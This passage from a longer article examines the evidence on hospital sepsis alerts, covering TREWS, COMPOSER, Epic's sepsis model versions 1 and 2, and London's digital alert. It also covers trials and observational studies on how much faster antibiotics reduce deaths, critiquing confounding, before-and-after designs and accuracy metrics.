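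One study showed that an alert can appear to save lives even when it has no medical content and no clinician sees it. Using past emergency visits from two health systems, the study simulated repeated coin flips for each patient from triage onward and "fired" an alert at the first head. A random 60% of the patients who had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L at that moment formed the "study" group, and everyone else was a control. Mortality was 3.3% in the study group and 6.4% among the controls in the first health system, and 3.6% against 5.1% in the second. The study patients also got antibiotics sooner, at a median of 2.2 hours against 4.6 in the first system. The difference in deaths remained after the usual adjustments for age, severity and other illnesses, but adjusting for whether the patient had a lactate result removed it.

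The last step had to work because the lactate result was what separated the groups. The exercise shows that this kind of bias can produce a mortality gap as large as the one reported for TREWS. Whether it did at Johns Hopkins depends on how closely doctors' confirmations of alerts matched their earlier suspicions of sepsis.

In *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) replied that doctors had ordered a lactate test before the alert for 74% of the promptly confirmed patients and 65% of the others, a much smaller difference than the one built into the coin-flip exercise. When they also adjusted for earlier orders of lactate, blood cultures and fluids, the time of day, and the numbers of recent admissions and recent alerts, the mortality difference shrank from 3.3 points to 2.7 (1.1 to 4.5). They also objected that real doctors would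 not respond to random alerts as the exercise assumed.

The reply answers the coin-flip exercise well but doesn't resolve the larger problem. Doctors had ordered blood cultures before the TREWS alert for 70% of the promptly confirmed patients, compared with 51% of the others, so someone already suspected infection in most of the patients credited to a quick response. The extra adjustments account for whether and when a doctor ordered cultures, but not for how strongly the doctor suspected infection. Recent admissions are also only a rough guide to whether a ward had enough nurses.

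Another way to check the result is to estimate how many deaths the faster antibiotics could plausibly have prevented. *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality* found that the apparent harm from delay varied with the adjustments researchers made. In its fullest analysis of patients treated within six hours, the odds of death rose by 7% per hour of delay in septic shock. The rise was 3% in sepsis without shock, and that estimate was compatible with no effect. At those rates, giving antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner would lower a death rate of about 18% by roughly 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points. This calculation is crude, because it applies a median time saving to everyone and uses rates from other patients, but it suggests that earlier antibiotics explain only part of the 2.7-point difference in mortality. Faster fluids, closer attention and differences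 between the patients might explain some of the rest.

### COMPOSER before and after

Boussina and colleagues in San Diego counted every patient who met the Sepsis-3 definition within 12 hours of arriving at either of the university's two emergency departments, whether or not anyone answered an alert. This avoided the problem of sorting patients by their doctors' responses. They compared 5,065 patients from the 705 days before COMPOSER went live in December 2022 with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

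A before-and-after comparison has a different weakness, because other things also change over time. Sepsis deaths rise in winter, and the period after the launch ran from December to April. To allow for such changes, the team used a Bayesian structural time-series model, a method developed by Google researchers that companies have used to judge whether an advertising campaign raised sales. The model uses data from the earlier months to estimate how the outcome varies with the season, the number of patients, their age and sex, their other illnesses, COVID-19 infection and initial SOFA score. It then predicts what would have happened in the later months without the intervention, and the estimated effect is the difference between that prediction and what actually happened.

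| Outcome | Before COMPOSER | Expected without it (95% interval) | Observed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0) | 9.5% |
| Full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0) | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3–84.4) | 84.6% |
| Fluids on time, for shock or low blood pressure | 54.2% | 53.9% (48.9–58.8) | 59.3% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7–34.2) | 31.8% |

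Mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5), a relative drop of 17%, which the team estimates meant 22 more survivors over five months. Bundle compliance rose by 5.0 percentage points (2.4 to 8.0). Patients' SOFA scores also worsened slightly less over the first 72 hours.

More than half of the estimated mortality effect comes from the model's prediction that mortality would rise. Observed mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, or 0.8 points, and a plain comparison of those two rates gives an interval from about 2.7 points lower to 1.1 points higher, which is compatible with no change. The predicted rise accounts for the other 1.1 points. A rise is reasonable to expect in winter, but the model's seasonal pattern was based on only 23 months of earlier data, all from during the pandemic.

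Mortality fell significantly at one of the two hospitals, a "safety net" hospital that serves many poorer patients, but did not change significantly at the other, a specialist academic center. The alert may help more where care has more room to improve, or one of the two results may be due to chance.

The change in treatment also seems too small to explain the size of the effect. A 5-point rise in bundle compliance among 1,152 patients means about 58 more received the full bundle. To account for 22 extra survivors, the bundle would have to have saved more than one in three of those 58. The alert could have helped in ways that compliance figures don't capture, since doses given after one hour and after two and a half hours both count as on time.

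Boussina and colleagues offer evidence on how the alert might have worked. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts with "Will Notify MD Immediately", and those patients got antibiotics sooner. In the team's worked example, an 80-year-old man would wait 7.7 hours from triage for antibiotics if the nurse chose that answer and 14.5 hours if the answer was "No Infection Suspected". But a nurse who calls the doctor has usually seen something worrying, and the doctor may see it too, so these patients might have been treated sooner even without the alert. The same group had found this problem in the TREWS study.

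The team reports that the hospitals had no other quality improvement project under way at the time, but launching COMPOSER was itself a large project. Preparation took six months and included staff surveys and teaching sessions. In their later paper on COMPOSER-LLM, Shashikumar and colleagues describe the fall in deaths as part of a quality improvement initiative. Training alone could have made staff more alert to sepsis, and five months is too short to tell whether the effect lasted. The team also did not look for harm among patients who set off an alert but did not have sepsis.

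Cull and colleagues (2023) also used a before-and-after design, with the same weakness, to study the introduction of Epic's model.

### When finding more sepsis lowers the death rate

Better detection can lower the sepsis mortality rate without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 10 die, a mortality of 10%. It then installs an alert that prompts doctors to test and treat 20 more patients, who now also meet the definition of sepsis but whose illness is mild and who would have recovered anyway. Mortality falls to 8.3% (10 of 120), a relative drop of 17%, although the number of deaths hasn't changed.

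This effect could have influenced the San Diego results, since an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count toward a sepsis label. The number of patients with sepsis rose from about 7.2 a day before COMPOSER to 7.9 after, while deaths among them barely changed, from roughly 0.74 a day to 0.75. Winter could explain both figures by bringing in more infections and making them deadlier, in which case the alert may have held deaths down. Extra mild cases labeled as sepsis could also explain them. The team found the same median SOFA score and lactate level in both periods, which is evidence against a large influx of milder patients, but an extra 10% of cases would hardly shift a median.

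Changes in record-keeping, already a problem in US billing data, can have the same effect. Biesack (2026), in *Beyond the Alert*, asks whether they explain part of the rise in Massachusetts, where sepsis hospitalizations more than tripled in a decade. In England, Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, warn that digital alerts often automate the coding of sepsis, and so change which patients are counted. They also describe a distortion in the opposite direction. If doctors treat an infection early enough to prevent organ failure, the patient never becomes a sepsis case, so the hospital's sepsis statistics omit its best results.

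### Silent alerts in North West London

One way around this is to select patients by the alert itself, before anyone has diagnosed them. Honeyford had done so in an earlier study, *Evaluating a digital sepsis alert in a London multi-site hospital network*, where the alert was introduced in phases. The software ran everywhere, but it ran silently in places that had not yet reached their launch date, so clinicians there could not see the alerts. The study compared patients whose alerts were visible with patients whose alerts were silent. Both groups had met the same criteria in the same software, so an increase in diagnoses could not change who was in the study.

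The study covered more than 21,000 alerts between October 2016 and May 2018, according to the Evening Times. HealthDay (2019) reports that the odds of dying in hospital within 30 days were 24% lower when clinicians could see the alert (odds ratio 0.76). Patients with visible alerts were also 35% more likely to get antibiotics within an hour. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a later summary by a regional research partnership, repeats the antibiotic figure but gives a 14% relative fall in mortality. It doesn't explain the difference, and the published odds ratio is the better guide.

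The groups still differed in where and when the patients were treated. To adjust for this, the researchers used inverse probability of treatment weighting, which gives more weight to patients who were unusual for their group. For example, if few patients with visible alerts were older, each older patient in that group would count for more, until the two groups had a similar age profile. But weighting can balance only recorded differences, and the data would not show whether a ward that was ready to start showing alerts first had better leadership or more staff.

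This alert uses fixed cut-offs rather than a machine-learning score. The slides *Evaluating a digital sepsis alert in a multi-site hospital*, by Honeyford, Costelloe and colleagues, list criteria such as a heart rate above 95, a temperature above 38.3°C, a systolic blood pressure below 90 or a lactate above 2. If the result is right, it supports telling clinicians about patients who meet simple criteria. Newer machine-learning models would then have to save more lives than such rules do to justify their extra complexity.

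The 2025 study tested whether the finding held more widely. It used records from 2010 to 2020 from four NHS trusts, the organizations that run hospitals in England. To limit the coding problem, Honeyford and colleagues included everyone with a bacterial infection serious enough to need admission, whether or not the record mentioned sepsis. For each trust, they fitted the mortality trend before the change, projected it forward and compared it with actual mortality.

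| Trust | What it introduced | Odds ratio for death, fully adjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paper screening tool | 0.93 (0.82–1.05) |
| B | Digital alert, adapted locally | 0.96 (0.88–1.05) |
| C | Digital alert supplied with the record system | 0.83 (0.75–0.91) |
| D | Electronic records, no sepsis tool | 1.27 (1.01–1.61) |

The unadjusted odds of death fell at all three trusts that introduced a screening tool. After adjustment for existing trends and the mix of patients, only Trust C had a clear fall. Trust C used the same commercial algorithm as the London network and introduced it during the period of the earlier study. It may well be part of that network, in which case this result comes from the same hospitals and does not independently confirm the earlier one. Trust B's digital alert did no better than Trust A's paper form.

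Trust D shows how the method can mislead. Deaths there rose after the trust introduced a new record system without a sepsis alert. The new system may have disrupted care, but an unrelated event in the same year might also explain the rise. Such an event could likewise make an alert at another trust appear to save lives.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Outcome studies are scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of systems for emergency care, found that only three of its 11 studies measured patient outcomes or treatment once an alert was in use. The three were a before-and-after study of a deep-learning alert, the TREWS study, and a randomized trial in Thailand.

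TREWS is now used beyond Johns Hopkins, but most results from the newer sites have appeared as product news. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reported in 2026 that the software was running in dozens of US hospitals and had found sepsis 2 to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods, with an 18% reduction in sepsis deaths. It also reported less serious illness and changes in length of stay at Cleveland Clinic, MemorialCare and the University of Rochester. The 18% closely matches the 2022 comparison of prompt and delayed confirmation at the original five hospitals, so it should not count as a new result. MLO's *Bayesian Health and Johns Hopkins University announce results that associate lives saved* repeats a lead time of 5.7 hours from the company's own 2022 announcement.

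The most relevant new hospital study covers deterioration from any cause. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes work by Nahass and colleagues on an alert that contacts the rapid response team automatically, without waiting for ward staff to decide to call. The alert was associated with more rapid response calls and fewer inpatient deaths. Automatic calls avoid the delay in responding to alerts that complicated the TREWS results, but this study was also observational, and it does not show how many of the patients who benefited had sepsis.

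## The case that the most widely installed scores perform poorly

The evidence from Johns Hopkins and San Diego comes from teams that tested their own models on their own patients. Far more hospitals use a model from Epic, and critics base their case mainly on that model. Hundreds of hospitals had it before independent researchers tested it at scale and found that it missed most cases of sepsis.

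Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hospitals could turn it on in their existing record system, and it did not need FDA review first, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic's documentation reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but customers had little outside evidence to check that against.

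An early test, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), had an Epic employee among its authors. It covered 8,206 hospitalizations at five Colorado hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the early warning score the hospitals already used. Patients counted as septic if their billing codes included sepsis, which was true of 18% of hospitalizations. A billing code doesn't show when sepsis began, so a high score could count as correct even if it rose after doctors had started to worry. The score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, perhaps partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

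### The 2021 Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Their definition of sepsis combined the CDC's surveillance criteria with a second rule, which required a sepsis billing code plus two SIRS criteria and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalizations (7%) involved sepsis.

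The AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), far below Epic's range. Michigan had set its alert threshold at 6, and the published totals give these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All hospitalizations | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%). Its specificity was 83%, and 12% of the hospitalizations it flagged involved sepsis (positive predictive value).

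MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time, which misreads the AUROC. The 63% means that when a patient with sepsis was paired with one without it, the patient with sepsis had the higher score in 63% of pairs. At a threshold of 6, the model classified about 80% of hospitalizations correctly, but that figure means little because software that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time.

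The model flagged about 21% of the septic patients who did not get antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards, a poor result for software meant to find these patients. The figure often given is 7%, which is 183 such patients divided by all 2,552 with sepsis, including those whom clinicians treated on time. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552, and 60% of those got timely antibiotics, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That leaves about 680 who did not, so the model flagged 183 of roughly 870 patients without timely treatment. In the other 660 true alerts, doctors gave antibiotics on time.

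The number of patients staff must assess to find one with sepsis depends on how often they respond to alerts. If they assessed each patient only at the first alert, they would have to see about eight patients to find one with sepsis at any later point in the stay. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for this approach, which does not fit a positive predictive value of 12%.) If they reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, the number would be 109.

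### Epic's reply

Epic first objected that the threshold of 6 was low. The company said it would suit a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", while doctors and nurses at the bedside would want a higher setting with fewer false alarms. But 6 was within the range Epic recommended, as Jercich points out in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have caught even fewer than the one in three cases caught at 6. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC measures performance across all thresholds.

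Epic also said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. But version 1's coefficients were fixed, so a hospital could adjust little besides the alert threshold and who received the alerts.

The objection about definitions is stronger. Epic had trained version 1 on patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis, and had dated sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. But he thought Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it, and clinicians miss some cases. In Colorado, with billing codes as the label, version 1 reached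 0.73, closer to Epic's range than to Michigan's 0.63. This suggests that the definition matters, although the hospitals differed as well. If the definition explains the gap, Epic's and Michigan's figures could both be accurate, and Michigan's would be more useful to a hospital that wants to find patients its doctors haven't yet noticed.

Epic drew the opposite conclusion from the 183 patients. It told TechTarget that the model is meant to find patients who are harder to recognize, that it can do so up to four hours before clinicians, and that in live use it would probably have identified those 183. A hospital would want to know about them, but staff would have received alerts on 38 patients for each one of the 183, and nobody knows how many would have been treated sooner. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News that the model offered "minimal benefit above usual clinical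 practice". A later University of Michigan study strengthened his case by finding that version 1 could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. Before Epic introduced its next, more complex model, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente warned in an editorial published with the Michigan study that hospitals might find such models impossible to check for themselves.

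### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic's changes addressed several of the criticisms. Besides adding local training, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

The main independent test of version 2 came from some of the same critics, including Wong and Singh. It covered 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them under the Sepsis-3 criteria. All four systems had trained the model on their own patients and were using it for live alerts. The researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases, then compared the trade-offs.

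| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before sepsis, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| AUROC before clinician recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead time before clinician recognition, hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
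| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 is clearly the better model. Researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients because version 1 was still running in the background, hidden from staff. Version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and, at the same sensitivity as version 2, PPVs from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold. At Michigan, version 1 caught 33% of cases with a PPV of 12% in 2021. Version 2 caught 60% there with a PPV of 13%, although the newer study used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency patients who were never admitted.

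Performance seems to depend about as much on the hospital as on the version. Version 1 had a higher AUROC at its best site (0.84) than version 2 had at Michigan (0.82). Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, which is within version 2's range. Developers of COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch have generally reported higher values, but with different patients and definitions.

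The differences in threshold between hospitals are a practical problem for a hospital that has just installed the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended starting with a threshold of 25. At Michigan, where catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 14, a threshold of 25 would have caught fewer. At Emory and MetroHealth, it would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms than the higher thresholds needed to catch 60% there.

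Version 2 is also less open to the complaint that the model merely follows the doctor. The researchers moved the reference point from the onset of sepsis to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, whichever came earliest. Version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Version 1 did not maintain even moderate performance in that comparison.

The lead times need more caution because they cover only the patients the model caught and are measured from the first score above the threshold, however early it came. In Oregon, a quarter of the caught patients had their first alert more than 81 hours before sepsis. An alert that early may have had nothing to do with the infection that followed, and few doctors would start antibiotics three days in advance. For about a quarter of the caught patients there, the model flagged sepsis no earlier than clinicians recognized it.

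### The patients with no early blood count

The study's 60% sensitivity excludes patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, who made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model flagged 60% of the remaining cases and none of the excluded ones, it gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases. The same calculation gives 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

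These patients are already very sick when they arrive, or become so within minutes, so a model that needs laboratory results could hardly warn anyone in time. Triage staff may recognize many of them without help, and faster blood counts would shorten the delay.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

A PPV of 13% to 26% means staff must assess between four and eight flagged patients to find one case. This calculation counts each visit once, but the typical patient at Michigan was scored 93 times. Wong and colleagues therefore also judged each score separately by checking whether sepsis followed within a set time.

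| Scores above the threshold for each one followed by sepsis | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| At any time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The first row shows how well the model tells a nurse whether a patient is about to become septic, and 96% to 98% of the high scores there are false alarms. The model also misses more by this measure. Only 25% to 44% of the scores recorded in the four hours before sepsis were above the threshold, because a patient's score can cross it once and then fall back.

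The table overstates the interruptions, because no hospital would send staff a separate alert for every high score. When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, the number of alerts dropped substantially, but most of the remaining ones were false. The last row of the table suggests that the model would be better used to put flagged patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay. Between one in four and one in eight of them would go on to develop sepsis.

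Tuttle and colleagues found a much wider gap between the two ways of counting. They studied 31,951 hospitalizations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, where version 2 ran without staff seeing its scores. Tufts had not trained the model on its own patients. When each hospitalization was counted once, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and, at a threshold of 25, a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5%. When each score was judged against the following eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

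They argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and excludes earlier alerts. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also went home sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm.

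The 0.62 is still hard to compare with the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found when they judged each score over four hours. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged the results, so they compared patients who had been in the hospital equally long. Pooling all the hours gives a higher AUROC, because high scores and sepsis are both concentrated soon after arrival. Tuttle and colleagues also describe their definition of organ dysfunction as a two-point rise in qSOFA, not the full SOFA score, so they may have counted different patients as having sepsis.

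When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They attribute the drop to early alerts, which patients who later develop sepsis often trigger and which then mute the model when its alerts matter most. If so, muting, the usual remedy for too many alerts, can suppress the most useful ones.

The benefit of local training, which Epic presents as a central improvement, remains uncertain. At Tufts, version 2 reached a per-patient AUROC of 0.86 without it, in the middle of the range for the four systems that had trained their own copies. The switch to decision trees or the better labels may have contributed more than local training. None of these studies compared trained and untrained copies on the same patients.

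### The pooled results and the hospitals still on version 1

Patel, Crusco and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York reviewed outside tests of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). They found 22 studies published between January 2018 and August 2025, three of which tested the sepsis model, on 922,754 patients at 11 sites. The pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval is below the 0.76 to 0.83 range given by Epic.

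Epic's figures were more optimistic for some tools than for others. Its index of general deterioration had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. Its score for the risk of dying within a year fell from 0.89 to 0.76. The sepsis model was one of three tools for which Epic's interval and the pooled interval did not overlap.

The average AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis is less reliable than it may seem from the total of 922,754 patients. Two of the three studies come from the University of Michigan and cover overlapping years, so they probably share patients. The third covered the other nine sites, where AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in that study, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. With so much variation,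 a hospital can infer little from the average about how the model would perform on its own patients. Patel and colleagues also left out preprints and papers without an AUROC. Tuttle and colleagues cite outside tests of version 1 with results as high as 0.83, so the pool lacks at least one favorable result.

Epic replied that most of the studies evaluated its first-generation models. This is true for the sepsis model, since all three pooled studies tested version 1. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson also pointed to the four-system validation of the current sepsis model and said that Epic already advises customers to test and adapt its tools locally.

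But many hospitals were still using version 1. In May 2025, two and a half years after the release of version 2, Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 health care organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. Wong and colleagues report that by August, version 2 had reached 95 organizations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organizations remained on version 1. More have probably switched since then. Training may be one obstacle, because Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters, which can take a small hospital years to accumulate.

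## The case that earlier detection mostly brings more treatment

Infectious-disease doctors doubt that faster treatment saves many lives outside the sickest patients. A more accurate score would resolve most of the complaints about Epic's model, but not this objection. An alert helps only if it leads staff to treat the patient sooner and the earlier treatment does some good. If the patient has no bacterial infection, antibiotics carry risks and no benefit.

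Chanu Rhee and Michael Klompas, Harvard researchers who study sepsis and antibiotic use, have made this argument mainly against SEP-1, the Medicare quality measure, rather than against machine-learning alerts. According to Winslow's *IDSA Sepsis Committee and SEP-1 Quality Measures*, a committee of the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) proposed in 2020 limiting SEP-1 to septic shock. In 2023 the IDSA and five other societies called on Medicare to retire the measure. *New Recommendations to Improve Sepsis Outcomes*, from SHEA, a society of hospital epidemiologists, explains that many serious conditions look like sepsis, and that pushing clinicians to treat them all as sepsis leads to overuse of broad-spectrum antibiotics. The argument extends to alerts because an alert usually prompts the same bundle of care that SEP-1 requires.

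### Patients who turn out to have something else

Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, had clinicians read the charts of 590 emergency patients at four US teaching hospitals. All the patients had a billing code for sepsis and met the SEP-1 criteria. The reviewers judged in hindsight that a condition other than bacterial infection was the main cause of illness in 155 patients (26%) and at least contributed in 291 (49%). These conditions were most often cancer, heart failure or an electrolyte disturbance.

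Some of the 155 probably also had a bacterial infection and needed the antibiotics. The reviewers also knew how each hospital stay had turned out, which the emergency doctors could not have known. Still, the hospital had coded these patients as having sepsis by discharge. An alert goes off much earlier, when doctors know less, so the share with some other illness is probably higher among flagged patients.

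### What an hour of delay costs

The most influential study of how quickly sepsis is treated came from New York, which in 2013 began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols and report on their patients. Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, analyzed 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals. They recorded how long staff took, from the start of the protocol, to take blood cultures, measure lactate and give antibiotics. Each extra hour was associated with 4% higher odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.05), after adjustment for age, other illnesses and severity. The increase was also 4% for each extra hour before antibiotics alone. For the first large infusion of fluid, it was 1% per hour, which was compatible with no effect.

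About 23% of the patients died, so 4% lower odds of death means roughly 0.7 fewer deaths per 100 patients. If the whole association were causal, hospitals would have to treat about 150 patients one hour sooner to prevent one death. That would be worthwhile across a whole state, but the benefit is much smaller than that claimed for some alerts.

Seymour and colleagues measured time from when staff began the protocol, by which point staff already suspected sepsis. An alert is supposed to shorten the time before that point. The association was similar when they measured from arrival in the emergency department instead, which supports applying the result to alerts. But every patient received the protocol within six hours of arrival, so the study has no data on patients whose sepsis goes unnoticed for a day.

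Confounding can distort such a study in either direction. Doctors treat the sickest patients fastest, which makes speed look harmful. In *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment*, a study of 24 Norwegian emergency departments, 13.6% of patients who got antibiotics within an hour of admission died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those who got them between two and three hours after admission. The opposite bias, already a concern in the TREWS study, arises because patients with a confusing illness tend to get treatment late and do badly whatever the timing.

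The New York team calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain its result. The factor would need to be at least twice as common among patients treated an hour later and raise the odds of death by more than 35%. One factor alone probably would not explain the result, but several together might, since the state's data did not record things like whether a patient was confused or needed an urgent procedure.

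The case for fast treatment is strongest in septic shock. In New York the association appeared stronger among patients on vasopressors. In the earlier analysis, the odds of death rose 7% for each hour of delay in patients with shock but only 3% in those with sepsis without shock, and the smaller figure was compatible with no effect. *Integrating Precision Sepsis Risk Stratification Into Systems-Based Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Ford, Nemati and colleagues, 2026) describes a multicenter study that used two deep-learning models to sort patients by their risk of sepsis and of shock. Prompt antibiotics were strongly associated with survival in patients who probably had sepsis, whatever their risk of shock. Modest delays were not associated with extra deaths in patients who only possibly had sepsis and were unlikely to develop shock. These findings support fast treatment for a somewhat wider group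 than the IDSA's proposal would cover. The study comes from the group that built COMPOSER, and that group has a commercial interest in sorting patients by risk.

However, *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality* found that, even among intensive care patients without shock, the odds of death were 4.3 times as high when treatment took more than three hours as when it took less than half an hour. At New York's 4% an hour, the odds would be about 1.1 times as high over the same period. The large gap suggests that the patients treated late differed in ways the adjustments didn't account for, though delay may also harm intensive care patients more. The study also looked separately at delays in recognizing sepsis, which an alert could shorten, and found no statistically significant increase in deaths until recognition took more than six hours.

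### Antibiotics in the ambulance

Patients who are treated quickly may differ from those treated later, and a randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning treatment at random. In the PHANTASi trial in the Netherlands (Alam et al., 2018), ambulance crews gave about 2,700 patients with suspected sepsis either an antibiotic on the way to hospital or usual care. The first group got antibiotics a median of 26 minutes before arrival and the usual-care group a median of 70 minutes after it, a difference of about an hour and a half. After 28 days, 8% of each group had died (relative risk 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.24).

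Critics of fast treatment often cite this result, which rules out a large benefit for patients like these, few of whom were in shock. But the result is consistent with the New York estimate. At 4% an hour, treating patients an hour and a half sooner would lower a death rate of 8% to about 7.5%, a relative risk of 0.94, and the trial's estimate was 0.95. A trial would need about 100,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an effect of this size, if it exists, justifies the extra treatment needed to achieve it.

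### Early goal-directed therapy

Much of the belief in fast, protocol-driven sepsis care goes back to a trial that Rivers and colleagues published in 2001. They randomly assigned 263 patients in one emergency department to standard care or to six hours of "early goal-directed therapy", in which staff gave fluids, vasopressors, blood transfusions and a heart stimulant to reach targets that included the pressure and oxygen level in a large central vein. In the standard care group, 46.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with 30% in the protocol group, or one fewer death for every six patients treated.

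Three much larger trials could not repeat the result. Mansoor, Ghassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department*, give the figures:

| Trial | Patients | Deaths with the protocol | Deaths with usual care | Measured at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS (United States, 2014) | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% | 60 days |
| ARISE (mainly Australia and New Zealand, 2014) | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% | 90 days |
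| ProMISe (United Kingdom, 2015) | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% | 90 days |

ProCESS also tested a simpler protocol without the central-vein measurements, and 18.2% of those patients died, which was not a significant difference either.

These trials compared aggressive care with usual care among patients whom doctors had already recognized and started treating, so they aren't evidence that early treatment doesn't matter. By 2014, usual care included much of what Rivers had recommended, and more than three-quarters of the patients across the three trials had received elements of the three-hour bundle before researchers assigned them to a group. The trials do show that more treatment in the first hours is not automatically better. They are also a reason to be cautious about reports that a sepsis intervention greatly reduced deaths at the institution that developed it.

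### What SEP-1 changed

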